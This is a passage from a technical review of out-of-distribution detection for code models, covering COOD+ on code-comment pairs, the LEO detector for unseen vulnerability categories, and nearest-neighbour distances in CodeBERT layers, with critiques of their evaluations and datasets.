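To train COOD+, Yan and colleagues replaced 1% of the training pairs with outliers of each kind, or 4% in total. The Python training set then had about 2,266 outliers of each kind and 217,577 familiar pairs. They write that nobody had yet applied this kind of weak supervision to code, but Bui had already trained code models with added outliers and an energy loss.

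The design comes from a detector for pictures and captions by Duong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *General-Purpose Multi-Modal OOD Detection Framework*. It has two parts, which train together. One is a margin loss on the similarities:

```
familiar pair i:  mean over other comments j of  max(0, m − s(t_i, c_i) + s(t_j, c_i))
outlier pair k:   mean over all comments j of    max(0, s(t_j, c_k) − m)
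```

With m = 0.2, a familiar function whose similarity is 0.7 to its own comment and 0.6 to another adds a penalty of 0.1 to the average. If the second similarity is 0.4, there is no penalty. A function from an outlier pair adds 0.3 for each comment with which it has a similarity of 0.5, even if that comment describes the function correctly.

The other part is a small rejection classifier. It takes the embeddings of the comment and the code, with their sum and difference, and outputs the probability p that the pair is familiar. The published formula for its loss leaves out the outliers and has the wrong sign. This must be a misprint, because a classifier that trained without outliers could not have produced the reported results. The final score multiplies the two parts:

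```
score = σ(s(t, c)) · p(t, c),   where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))
```

For example, a familiar pair with a similarity of 0.8 and p = 0.95 would score 0.66. A mismatched pair with a similarity of 0 and the same p would score 0.48, and a buggy function with a similarity of 0.8 and p = 0.05 would score 0.03. A low p can reduce the score more than a low similarity can, because p can fall almost to zero, whereas cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, which keeps σ(s) between 0.27 and 0.73.

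For comparison, Yan and colleagues gave the same outliers to three other methods. Energy-based outlier exposure applies the energy margin loss of Liu and colleagues to the yes-or-no classifier. They fine-tuned CuBERT, another pretrained code transformer, as a plain classifier of familiar and unfamiliar pairs. 2P-CuBERT first trains on artificial bugs and exists only for Python. The last two rows show each part of COOD+ alone. Figures are AUROC in per cent, with Python before Java.

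| Detector | Stack Overflow | Mismatched | Shuffled comment | Misused variable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based outlier exposure | 99.0 / 99.5 | 91.2 / 88.8 | 98.4 / 98.7 | 94.8 / 92.3 | 96.0 / 94.8 |
| CuBERT | 92.6 / 82.6 | 91.1 / 49.4 | 88.9 / 50.1 | 60.9 / 68.0 | 86.1 / 62.5 |
| 2P-CuBERT | 92.3 / – | 84.4 / – | 86.4 / – | 92.9 / – | 88.5 / – |
| COOD+ | 98.8 / 99.3 | 99.5 / 99.6 | 98.0 / 97.1 | 97.9 / 91.1 | 98.6 / 96.8 |
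| COOD+, similarity only | 93.9 / 93.7 | 99.9 / 99.7 | 82.6 / 83.2 | 52.6 / 50.1 | 85.8 / 82.5 |
| COOD+, classifier only | 96.5 / 98.7 | 74.3 / 64.6 | 97.5 / 95.4 | 95.7 / 94.1 | 90.4 / 88.2 |

Most of the improvement over the text baselines comes from the outliers, and the design of COOD+ adds less. The energy score on GraphCodeBERT reached at most 66.0% overall for Python without outliers and 96.0% with them. COOD+ gained another 2.7 points.

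The gap between COOD+ and energy-based outlier exposure is wider in FPR95, the share of outliers accepted as familiar. COOD+ accepts 4.1% for Python and 8.5% for Java, compared with 20.0% and 23.2% for energy-based outlier exposure. Most of this gap comes from mismatched pairs, of which energy-based outlier exposure accepts 50.0% for Python and 62.1% for Java, while COOD+ accepts less than 1%. Averaged over the other three kinds of outlier, energy-based outlier exposure is one point ahead in AUROC for Java (96.8% against 95.8%), and COOD+ is 0.9 points ahead for Python. The added complexity of COOD+ is therefore mainly worthwhile where comments may belong to the wrong code.

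### Why it needs both parts

In the COOD+ ablation, training on example outliers did not help every kind of score. After training on more than 2,000 buggy Python functions, the similarity part alone still detected misused variables no better than chance. The classifier alone detected them well, and for Java it did better than the full COOD+. But it missed many mismatched code-comment pairs, which the similarity part detected almost perfectly.

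Duong and colleagues had found that the two parts complemented each other in a similar way on captioned bird photographs. The classifier also missed mismatched pairs there, and the similarity score missed matching pairs from a new collection of bird pictures. On code, however, the similarity score recognised most of the Stack Overflow pairs. Combining the two parts therefore transferred from pictures to code, though the similarity score's weakness was different.

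Replacing GraphCodeBERT with CodeBERT, UniXcoder or ContraBERT made little difference. Overall AUROC was between 97.8% and 98.6% for Python and between 95.4% and 96.8% for Java. CodeBERT does not use the data-flow graph, yet its AUROC was within 0.1 points of GraphCodeBERT's for Python and 1.4 for Java. Yan and colleagues give only overall figures for this comparison, so the graph may still help with misused variables. They suggest that the method would suit large language models but did not try it on any.

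### How far to trust the bug detection

The 97.9% for misused variables in Python may be too high, because the test set is unbalanced. By Yan's counts, it has about 1,300 more familiar pairs than an even split into five groups would give, and about 1,300 fewer with a misused variable. The mutation algorithm probably could not insert a bug into some 1,300 functions, perhaps because they had too few variables, and these functions then stayed in the familiar group. If so, about 30% of the familiar test functions could not contain this kind of bug, and a classifier could raise its score just by recognising very simple functions. The Java counts are even, and COOD+ scored 91.1% there.

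All the bugs are also artificial. Yan and colleagues avoided collections of real bugs because these lack comments, do not cover the right languages, or would introduce code from a new source. This choice keeps differences in code source out of the comparison, but a classifier trained on thousands of bugs generated by one algorithm may learn patterns specific to that algorithm.

Bugs would also be much rarer in real code than in the test. If one Python function in a hundred misused a variable, COOD+ at the usual threshold would catch about 94 of the 100 buggy functions in a set of 10,000, but it would also flag about 495 correct ones. Only about one warning in six would be right.

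### Filtering and code search

Yan and colleagues also tested whether detection helps the search model. They replaced 15% of the test pairs with outliers: 5% from Stack Overflow, 5% with shuffled comments and 5% with misused variables. They then removed the outliers, first using the true labels and then using each detector with a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar pairs. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the right function, multiplied by 100, with Python before Java.

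| Test pairs | GraphCodeBERT | Energy-based outlier exposure | COOD | COOD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 / 69.1 | 50.1 / 46.3 | 68.5 / 68.9 | 69.7 / 69.5 |
| With 15% outliers | 65.9 / 65.0 | 43.7 / 37.8 | 64.7 / 64.9 | 65.7 / 64.5 |
| Outliers removed by true label | 70.2 / 69.1 | 44.9 / 38.9 | 69.0 / 69.4 | 70.2 / 69.9 |
| Filtered by the detector | – | 46.8 / 39.3 | 70.3 / 71.0 | 73.1 / 73.2 |

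The outliers lowered GraphCodeBERT's score by 4.8% for Python and 5.9% for Java. If the familiar Python queries kept their average of 70.24, the outliers averaged about 41, because 0.85 · 70.24 + 0.15 · 41 ≈ 65.85. The same estimate for Java is about 42. The model therefore still ranked the right function fairly high for many outliers, so a filter that removes them all also removes good answers.

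Filtering with COOD+ gave a higher score than removing exactly the outliers, 73.1 against 70.2 for Python. Yan and colleagues think the detector also removed low-quality pairs that resemble outliers. Their figures imply that the 5% of familiar pairs it discarded had an average score of at most about 16 for Python and 8 for Java, so the search nearly always failed on these queries. This is expected because the search ranks functions by the same similarity that enters the COOD+ score, and it tends to rank the right function low when that function's similarity to the query is low. Declining to answer such queries may be sensible, but it doesn't make the search any better at them. Removing the hardest queries would also raise the original model's score.

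A search engine could not apply this filter, as tested, to its users' queries. COOD+ needs both a comment and a function, and the test supplies each query with its correct function, which in real use is what the user is looking for. The engine could score the query with the top search result instead, but then a low score might mean either an unfamiliar query or a bad result, and Yan and colleagues do not test this. The filter as tested would suit another job, such as cleaning a collection of commented functions before training a model on it.

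Energy-based outlier exposure seems to make search much worse, with a score at least 19 points below GraphCodeBERT's in every comparison. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the use of a yes-or-no classifier and describe it as a trade-off between detection and the main task. But COOD+ detects outliers without any loss on the original test, so detection itself cannot be the cause. Yan and colleagues don't report the search score of a yes-or-no classifier trained without outliers, which would show how much of the loss comes from the outlier training.

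The exact size of the loss is also doubtful. Removing the outliers by true label leaves a subset of the original test pairs, but that subset scores 44.9 for Python, well below the 50.1 on the full set. The removed 15% would have to average about 80 to explain the difference, and about 88 for Java. For the other three models, the two scores differ by at most about one point.

Training on outliers can also make a model worse at its main task when inputs are unusual. In an experiment with an image network, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes but significantly reduced accuracy on unusual pictures of known ones. COOD+ may show the same effect. By the estimate used above, its search score on the Java outliers is about 34, compared with 42 for GraphCodeBERT. The two scores are almost equal for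 Python.

### Outliers of a kind not seen in training

The main argument for training on outliers of the four kinds is that they are easy to produce and people can check a few thousand of them by hand. The results support this training for failures that a developer can name in advance. Yan and colleagues also want to protect models from unforeseen inputs, but their experiments do not test that, because the test outliers come from the same four procedures as the training outliers. Bui and Yu's experiment with energy scores has the same limitation. The detector might well miss a pair from another question-and-answer site, or a function with a wrong operator instead of a wrong variable.

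Work on other kinds of data gives reason for caution. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *AnoOnly* (2023) trained detectors on one, three or five classes of anomalies and found that they did worse on classes they had not seen. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) found that training on labelled anomalies that resembled normal data tended to make detectors much worse at finding different anomalies, while training on anomalies that looked clearly different from normal data was more helpful. Functions with one misused variable look almost exactly like normal code, so they may be a risky choice of training outlier for anyone who mainly wants to detect unfamiliar kinds of anomalies.

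A specialised design may also matter less with this many examples. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou et al., 2026) compared 36 algorithms on 61 datasets. On tabular data with labels for 1% of the anomalies, the best specialised method had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.555, against 0.521 for CatBoost, a general-purpose classifier. With labels for 10%, CatBoost scored 0.715 and that method 0.666. General classifiers also did better when the test anomalies came from a different distribution. A plain classifier is therefore worth including as a baseline in any test on unseen kinds of code.

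One could run such a test on the existing benchmark by training COOD+ on three kinds of outlier and testing it on the fourth, leaving out each kind in turn. If AUROC on the omitted kind fell to COOD's level, training on labelled outliers would have helped only with the kinds included in training. An AUROC below COOD's would mean that this training had made the detector worse at detecting the omitted kind.

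Yan's dissertation does not report this experiment. It repeats the published results and adds the sizes of the data splits and the full figures for a conformal prediction check that the paper only summarises. Yan also explains that the method remains untested on detecting duplicate or defective code because the available datasets for those tasks have no comments. The more recent vulnerability study by Ievtushenko and colleagues removes all comments and trains without outliers, so it does not settle the question either.

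## Can a detector recognise a type of vulnerability absent from training?

COOD+ was trained on labelled examples of each kind of outlier. No such examples exist for kinds of vulnerability that are still unknown, and new categories appear every year. Nguyen and colleagues built a detector called LEO for this setting and compared it with their adapted versions of three image detectors.

### One weakness category against another

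The data come from DiverseVul, a collection of 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 non-vulnerable C and C++ functions from open-source projects. It covers 150 categories of the CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, of which Nguyen and colleagues chose 13 common ones. In each experiment they trained on functions from one to three of these categories, held out 20% of those functions, and tested on vulnerable functions from another category. For example, they trained a model on incorrect authorization (CWE-863), where a program checks a user's rights wrongly, and tested it on improper authentication (CWE-287), where a program fails to establish who the user is. The detector only has to judge whether a function comes from the training categories, not whether it is vulnerable.

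They expected image methods to struggle with the harmless statements that functions share and with the variety of flaws under one label. These two lines, for example, could both cause a buffer overflow:

```
strcpy(buffer, input);           // never checks the size of the input
if (i < MAX) table[i] = value;   // never checks that i is not negative
```

Contrastive learning by label would pull the two functions together, although the faulty statements have little in common.

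### How LEO works

LEO tries to find the statements that matter and then group the flaws by pattern:

1. An encoder turns each of the function's first 100 statements into a vector.
2. A selection network gives each statement a probability of being relevant to the label, and a random draw with that probability keeps or drops it.
3. A classifier predicts "vulnerable" or "non-vulnerable" from the kept statements. The two networks train together, so the selection network improves by keeping statements that predict the label.
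4. The classifier also trains on random halves of each function. Without this step, the selection network could keep the first statement of every vulnerable function and the last of every harmless one, and the classifier could read the answer from the position alone.
5. In each training batch, k-means clustering sorts the vulnerable functions into K groups by their kept statements. A contrastive loss then pulls each group together and pushes everything else away from it.
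6. After training, k-means divides all the training functions into K clusters. A new function's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster.

Step 5 uses the supervised contrastive loss, with clusters in place of classes, and computes it from the cosine similarity between functions. To compute the similarity, LEO joins a function's statement vectors end to end. If dropped statements become zeros, as the selection formula implies, two functions whose only kept statement is the same `strcpy` call have a similarity of 0 when the call is on line 3 of one and line 8 of the other. The clusters could therefore depend on where a flaw occurs, even though they are meant to group flaws by pattern.

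The batches may also be too small. About 5% of DiverseVul's functions are vulnerable, so a batch of 128 would contain about seven unless Nguyen and colleagues rebalanced the batches. At K = 9, the highest value they tried, most of those seven would have no partner.

### Results on an easy and a hard pair

The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in per cent. The softmax row uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a vulnerability classifier. SSD is an image detector that combines contrastive learning with the Mahalanobis score. Nguyen and colleagues added the vulnerability detectors VulDeePecker, CodeBERT and the graph network ReGVD as baselines.

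| Detector | CWE-863, tested on CWE-287 | CWE-269, tested on CWE-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 50.0 / 80.3 | 79.4 / 69.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 71.2 / 79.3 | 80.3 / 70.1 |
| SSD | 47.0 / 82.6 | 79.9 / 72.7 |
| VulDeePecker | 48.5 / 79.2 | 83.9 / 74.7 |
| CodeBERT | 53.8 / 78.5 | 88.4 / 65.6 |
| ReGVD | 66.2 / 80.4 | 93.7 / 61.0 |
| LEO | 33.3 / 87.1 | 76.9 / 79.3 |

LEO did best on both pairs, but it is not reliable. It accepted a third of the unfamiliar functions on the easy pair and more than three quarters on the hard pair, where it was trained on improper privilege management (CWE-269) and tested on the exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200).

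The easy result also depends on very few functions. The FPR95 figures for CWE-287 are all multiples of 1/65 or 1/66, so the test set must have had about 66 functions. LEO accepted 22 of them and SSD accepted 31. The margin of error on LEO's 33.3% is therefore about 11 points either way. The figures probably come from single runs. Nguyen and colleagues write that they averaged several, but averages would rarely come out as whole numbers of functions in all 21 results for this category.

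The more elaborate image methods barely outperformed softmax when the training data came from one category. Across the six such pairs in the main experiments, average AUROC was 72.5% for softmax, 72.9% for outlier exposure and 72.8% for SSD, compared with 80.8% for LEO. Softmax had the lowest average FPR95 of all the baselines. SSD did better when the training data covered two or three categories, with an average AUROC of 80.2% over four experiments, compared with 73.4% for softmax and 86.7% for LEO. Outlier exposure was again close to softmax, but Nguyen and colleagues do not identify the example outliers it used, so its results are as hard to interpret as those in CodeS.

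### Where LEO's advantage comes from

For the ablation, Nguyen and colleagues removed the contrastive loss and the training on random halves but kept the statement selection and the Mahalanobis score. The table shows the AUROC of softmax, this reduced version and the full method.

| Training categories | Test category | Softmax | Reduced LEO | LEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 269 | 200 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 79.3% |
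| 94 | 20 | 75.6% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| 287 | 416 | 67.9% | 63.0% | 76.8% |
| 863, 287 | 20 | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.8% |
| 863, 862 | 287 | 80.0% | 79.2% | 90.5% |
| 287, 862, 94 | 416 | 67.5% | 64.4% | 85.0% |

Without clustering and the random halves, selecting statements and measuring Mahalanobis distance was no better than softmax, so the whole improvement depends on those two parts. The ablation removed both at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

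The LEO paper's main argument about code is that contrastive learning must respect the different patterns within a label. It cites SSD's weaker results as evidence, but SSD also lacks LEO's statement selection and random halves, which could explain the difference. A direct test would compare LEO at K = 1, where all vulnerable functions form one group, with LEO at a higher K. The paper lists 1 among the values tried but does not report results for each value.

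### Does LEO recognise the category or the vulnerability?

The familiar side of these tests mixes vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions, while all the unfamiliar functions are vulnerable. A score that reacts to any vulnerability, whatever its category, would therefore beat chance. Let v be the share of vulnerable functions on the familiar side, and let a be the AUROC with which the score separates vulnerable functions from harmless ones. Between a familiar vulnerable function and an unfamiliar one, the score can only guess, so

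```
AUROC = v · 50% + (1 − v) · a
```

If v is 5.4%, the share in DiverseVul as a whole, and a is 80%, the result is 78.4%. A detector could therefore come close to LEO's 79.3% on the hard pair without any ability to recognise a new category.

Both softmax and LEO could work this way. The classifier learns from few vulnerable functions, so it may be less sure of them, and they may lie far from the centres of clusters that are mostly harmless code. To rule this out, one could compare the unfamiliar functions only with held-out vulnerable functions from the training categories, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report doing so. Another control is to pair each vulnerable function with its patched version, as Ievtushenko and colleagues did in 2026.

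### Is a CWE category a distribution?

CWE categories describe the cause of a flaw, so functions with different flaws may not look different overall. Non-vulnerable functions are even more loosely connected to their category. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) audits DiverseVul and two similar datasets and notes that a non-vulnerable function takes the CWE of the commit it came from. For example, a non-vulnerable function labelled CWE-863 is one that came from a commit fixing an authorization flaw. If such functions make up most of a category, its distribution depends largely on which projects had that kind of flaw, and a detector could tell two categories apart by the differences between projects.

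The categories also overlap. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on a single CWE also caught vulnerable functions from other categories, particularly the memory errors CWE-119, CWE-125 and CWE-787. In one of LEO's pairs, integer overflow (CWE-190) is the familiar category and memory-buffer errors (CWE-119) are the unfamiliar one. A program can fit both categories if it multiplies two large sizes, overflows the product, reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. About 14% of the vulnerable functions in Zhang and Chen's corrected dataset have more than one CWE, and Nguyen and colleagues do not explain where they put such functions.

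Two of LEO's test categories, improper input validation (CWE-20) and the exposure of sensitive information (CWE-200), are especially vague. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, discourages labellers from using them because a label should name the specific cause of a flaw. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of encryption software that could reuse a number meant to be used only once. An attacker could then recover a secret key, so the record carries CWE-200, but the underlying flaw is the reuse. Functions that share a consequence may have no code pattern in common. Three of the six single-category pairs in LEO's main experiments, including the hard one, use CWE-20 or CWE-200 as the unfamiliar category.

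### Renaming removes some of the evidence

Before training, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all user-defined variable and function names with generic ones, and all strings with a single token. A function that deletes an account without checking the caller's rights would change like this:

```
int delete_user(int id) {        int func1(int var1) {
    return remove_record(id);        return func2(var1);
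}                                }
```

Renaming prevents a project's vocabulary from revealing its category, but nothing in the right-hand version shows that a check is missing, and `func2` could even be the check. Renaming hides less of the evidence for memory errors, since array indices and library calls such as `strcpy` can remain visible.

Incorrect authorization and improper authentication should therefore be hard to tell apart after renaming, and people confuse them too. In 15.3% of the 434 CVEs (entries in the public list of known vulnerabilities) whose CWE Nong and colleagues confirmed as wrong, people had confused different kinds of access-control failure, most often authentication with authorization. Yet this pair was the easiest of the six for LEO, which makes it more likely that LEO was responding to something else, such as a project's coding style or the difference between vulnerable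 and harmless functions.

The renaming may also have put CodeBERT at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the baselines too, so CodeBERT received code without the meaningful names it had learned from in pretraining. Its results here are weak evidence about how pretrained models perform on ordinary code.

### How many of the labels are right?

Datasets like DiverseVul take their labels from commits that fixed a known vulnerability. Zhang and Chen give an example from BigVul, a similar dataset, in which one commit to the compression library zstd changed four functions. BigVul labels all four vulnerable and categorises them as race conditions. Only one contained the flaw, which was a missing check on the size of a buffer. The commit only added logging statements to the other three.

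Zhang and Chen used AI agents to rebuild old versions of the programs and try to trigger each reported flaw. Of the 18,945 functions labelled vulnerable in DiverseVul, the audit confirmed 55.7% and relabelled 10.6% as non-vulnerable. The remaining third was left undecided and may include real flaws that the agents failed to trigger. Two human reviewers, who did not know the agents' verdicts, supported 90 of 100 sampled confirmations and 98 of 100 sampled corrections for DiverseVul. DiverseVul's creators put its label accuracy at 60%, according to *Data and Context Matter* (2025). Researchers still build on the dataset, and Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) call its annotations reliable in *VulDec*.

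The categories are even less certain. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) found that only 43.0% of DiverseVul samples had the same CWE as the current record in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), largely because DiverseVul's labels were outdated or missing. *R+R* (2025) describes another cause in related datasets, where a fixing commit also contains changes unrelated to the flaw.

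The NVD's labels are also imperfect, but they are much more often imprecise than false. Nong and colleagues had an AI system audit 15,556 NVD records against the code and patches. The system chose the same category as the NVD in 49.7% of cases and rated the NVD's choice defensible in another 31.4%. It found that 3.6% of the labels contradicted the evidence. In most of the remaining cases, the system's own choice was wrong.

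Wrong category labels could make LEO look worse than it is. If 20% of the functions labelled unfamiliar belonged to the training category, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only 0.8 · 100% + 0.2 · 50% = 90%. Errors that follow project boundaries could instead make LEO look better, because differences between projects would help it tell familiar functions from unfamiliar ones. Repeating the experiment on corrected labels would show which effect is larger. Zhang and Chen did this for five ordinary vulnerability classifiers, and their F1 scores on DiverseVul fell by 0.05 to 0.09 when the test labels changed.

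### The image methods left out

Nguyen and colleagues excluded three more recent image detectors because these rely on properties of visual data. One of them, CSI, trains on altered copies of each picture, such as rotations, but a function has no equivalent of rotation. One could try behaviour-preserving edits instead, although the result would be a new method.

The argument does not apply to the energy score, nearest neighbours, or ODIN without its nudge. All three could run on the networks in these experiments. Nearest neighbours would be the most useful addition, because LEO also scores a function by its distance from the training data. Running both scores on LEO's trained network would show whether the improvement depends on Mahalanobis distance or only on the better embeddings.

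### Newer models and unseen vulnerability types

More recent work mostly tries to find unseen types of vulnerability instead of flagging them as unfamiliar. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a language model trained to reason about possible flaws. Its F1 score on C functions was 0.776 for categories left out of that training and 0.737 on the full test set. For Python, the scores were 0.719 and 0.723. A version without the reasoning did 12.9% worse on the unseen C categories and 37.6% worse on the unseen Python ones. A category left out of the final training stage may still be familiar to a large model from pretraining, so "absent from training" is a weaker condition here than for LEO's small network.

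*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) trains small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of five language models, using four CWE categories. In paired comparisons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the probes were right in 62% to 69% of cases on 234 CVEs of other types and in 65% to 80% on 169 CVEs that overlapped with the training categories. The probes therefore pick up something that the unseen types share with the known ones. If the same is true of LEO's embeddings, a new type of flaw could lie close to a familiar one, which would help a vulnerability classifier but make the flaw harder to flag as new.

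*ANVIL* (2024) treats vulnerable lines as anomalies for a language model and needs no labelled vulnerabilities, so it does not divide vulnerability types into seen and unseen as LEO does. But an unusual line is not necessarily dangerous. Vulnerable lines are also rare, making up only 235 of the more than 112,000 lines in its test data.

A change of dataset may be a greater risk than a new type of vulnerability. Li, Bui and colleagues trained UniXcoder, a pretrained code model, on BigVul. Its score fell from 0.776 on BigVul's own test data to 0.519 on a manually checked benchmark, which is close to guessing. *Evaluating the Out-of-Domain Generalization in Source Code Vulnerability Detection* (Viet, Kim and Quang, 2026) reports a smaller drop for CodeBERT, from an F1 score of 0.79 on one dataset of real functions to 0.65 on a synthetic one. Neither study tested whether an out-of-distribution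 detector would have warned of the failure. LEO's experiments don't show this either, because their in-distribution and out-of-distribution data both come from DiverseVul.

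## Which layer and distance best separate unfamiliar code in a pretrained model?

LEO needed its own network and training procedure. A simpler option is to take a pretrained code encoder, choose one of its layers, and measure how far a new function lies from the training functions at that layer. Ievtushenko and colleagues tried this on CodeBERT with hundreds of combinations of layer, distance and fine-tuning. Their unfamiliar functions came from withheld projects, later dates and new kinds of fix, all of which a deployed vulnerability detector is likely to encounter.

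### Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions

They merged three datasets of C and C++ functions (PrimeVul, TitanVul and VulGate) and kept only pairs that consist of a vulnerable function and its patched version. All the flaws concern memory or other resources and belong to seven CWE categories. Of 12,190 pairs, 8,065 remained after cleaning. A pair might look like this:

```
Vulnerable                      Patched
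if (n > 0)                      if (n > 0 && n <= MAX)
    memcpy(buf, src, n);            memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

The test set has 845 pairs in five groups. The first two groups count as familiar and the other three as unfamiliar.

| Group | Pairs (about) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 238 | An ordinary held-out sample |
| Seen pattern | 160 | The fix resembles fixes in the training data |
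| New pattern | 178 | A known CWE category, but an unseen kind of fix |
| New project | 148 | Whole projects withheld from training, such as krb5 and postgres |
| Later date | 121 | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 |

Ievtushenko and colleagues defined fix patterns by clustering the changed lines within each CWE category according to their short character sequences. They withheld projects first, then the 2024 records, then the fix patterns. A function in the new-project group can therefore also date from 2024 or have an unfamiliar fix, so the groups do not fully isolate the three causes.

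All three are same-class shifts, because the correct label is still "vulnerable" or "patched". So a warning is useful mainly where the classifier makes more mistakes.

### How whitening changes the nearest neighbour

The embeddings of a pretrained transformer tend to point in roughly the same direction, so the cosine similarity between any two is close to 1. A few directions with large variance also dominate the comparison. Whitening corrects both problems in three steps:

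1. Compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training embeddings, and write Σ as UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the directions of variation, and the diagonal of Λ contains the variance along each.
2. Subtract μ from every embedding and rotate the result onto those directions.
3. Divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.

```
z(x) = (Λ + εI)^(−1/2) Uᵀ (h(x) − μ),   with ε = 0.00001
```

The small ε prevents division by a number close to zero. The detector then finds the k training functions n_1 to n_k that are most similar to the new one and averages their similarities:

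```
distance_k(x) = 1 − (1/k) · [cos(z(x), z(n_1)) + ... + cos(z(x), z(n_k))]
```

Suppose the training embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a mean of (10, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. Whitening subtracts 10 from the first coordinate and divides the result by 2, and it divides the second coordinate by 0.2.

| | Raw embedding | Cosine with new function | Whitened embedding | Cosine with new function |
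|---|---|---|---|---|
| New function | (12, 0.2) | – | (1, 1) | – |
| Training function A | (8, 0.1) | 0.99999 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.32 |
| Training function B | (12, 0.3) | 0.99997 | (1, 1.5) | 0.98 |

Before whitening, both training functions look almost identical to the new one, and A is slightly closer. After whitening, B is clearly the nearest neighbour.

### The best settings

The next table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the three unfamiliar groups. "Best" is the AUROC at the method's best setting, and "average" is the mean over all its settings.

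| Embedding and distance | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened, nearest neighbours | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| Raw, nearest neighbours | 71.0% | 57.6% |
| Raw, diagonal Mahalanobis | 54.7% | 51.3% |

The 73.9% comes from CodeBERT without fine-tuning, at layer 3 of 12, with one neighbour. Performance fell steadily as k grew, with a best mean AUROC of 72.1% for k = 3, 67.6% for k = 10 and 59.8% for k = 100. Layer made less difference:

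| Layer | Best mean | New pattern | New project | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 71.1% | 66.8% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 69.7% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 70.6% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| 8 | 70.0% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 74.3% |
| 10 | 70.4% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 70.8% | 70.6% | 74.8% | 72.9% |

The last three columns give the best result for each group separately, so the figures in a row can come from different settings. The three figures for layer 3 average 75.5%, higher than any single setting's average. Given this table and the figures for k = 1, the best overall setting must have scored about 68–70% on new patterns, 72–75% on new projects and 77–79% on later dates.

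The best layer also depends on the kind of shift. Layers 3 and 4 were best for new projects and later dates, but layer 10 was best for new fix patterns.

Ievtushenko and colleagues interpret the 50.0% at layer 0 as evidence that token embeddings without context carry no signal about the distribution. But they take each embedding from a marker at the start of the input. At layer 0 that marker has the same vector for every program, so any detector would score exactly 50%. Averaging the layer-0 vectors of the program's own tokens would test their interpretation, and that average might separate unfamiliar code well, since new projects introduce new names.

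### Did the test data choose the setting?

Three versions of CodeBERT, 13 layers, eight values of k and two treatments of the embeddings give 624 combinations for nearest neighbours alone. The unfamiliar groups exist only in the test set, and Ievtushenko and colleagues mention no validation set for choosing among the combinations. They therefore almost certainly chose the best setting on the same functions they used to measure its performance, which makes 73.9% somewhat optimistic.

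The bias is probably a few points at most. Layers 3, 4 and 5 all reached between 73.4% and 73.9%, so the result does not depend on one particular layer. If each pair is counted once, the mean AUROC has a sampling error of roughly three points either way. The decline with k is much larger than that. The advantage of whitening is about the same size as the sampling error, but it also appears in the average over all settings, so it is probably real. The difference between layers 3 and 5 is too small to be meaningful.

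The choice of familiar functions may also have helped the detector. About 40% of them are in the seen-pattern group, which Ievtushenko and colleagues selected because the fixes resemble those in training. Ordinary new code from a known project would be less familiar on average. Ievtushenko and colleagues do not report FPR95, so it is unclear how many false alarms the detector would raise at a practical threshold.

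### The Mahalanobis baseline was a weak version

Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude from the 54.7% that code forms many separate clusters instead of a single Gaussian one. Their Mahalanobis score used the variance of each coordinate but ignored the correlations between coordinates, which whitening takes into account.

Correlations can greatly change the distance. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) is ordinary, but (1, −1) is very unusual. The diagonal version gives both points a squared distance of 2, while the full version gives about 1.05 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1).

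A fairer baseline would have taken almost no extra work. With a single mean for all the training functions, the full squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of the whitened vector z(x). Separate means for the vulnerable and patched classes should add little here, because the two functions in each pair are so alike that the class means must be close.

The full version might still have done badly. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tested it on text, using RoBERTa without fine-tuning and treating some topics in a news collection as familiar and the others as outliers. It reached 55.0%, compared with 81.6% for nearest neighbours. The conclusion about separate clusters may therefore be right, and the decline with larger k supports it, but the diagonal baseline adds little evidence.

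### Near copies and shortened functions

Ievtushenko and colleagues say k = 1 works well because a function is familiar if it matches even one recurring pattern in the training data. A less interesting explanation is that the training and test sets share near copies. They removed exact duplicates by comparing hashes, but a function that developers patched twice could appear in two pairs that differ by only a few lines. If one pair is in the training set and the other is in a familiar test group, the test function's nearest neighbour will be its near copy. Functions from withheld projects would rarely have one.

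This would also explain why early layers do well, since they are thought to encode mainly surface syntax. Repeating the test after running a clone detector over the data, as Bui and Yu did for contest programs, would show how much of the 73.9% depends on near copies.

The inputs also differ from what a deployed detector would receive. CodeBERT reads at most 512 tokens, so for pairs longer than 1,500 characters, Ievtushenko and colleagues kept only the lines that the patch changed and up to eight lines of surrounding context. This keeps the flaw in the input, but new code can't be trimmed this way because the location of the patch isn't known. The reported distances were therefore measured on code around a known fix. In a whole function, unrelated statements would contribute more to the embedding, which could hide a new fix pattern or make a new project's style easier to recognise.

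The effect of date is also uncertain, because the 2024 records may come disproportionately from one of the three source datasets. If that dataset formats its code differently, some of the extra distance would reflect the source rather than the date.

### Fine-tuning made little difference on code

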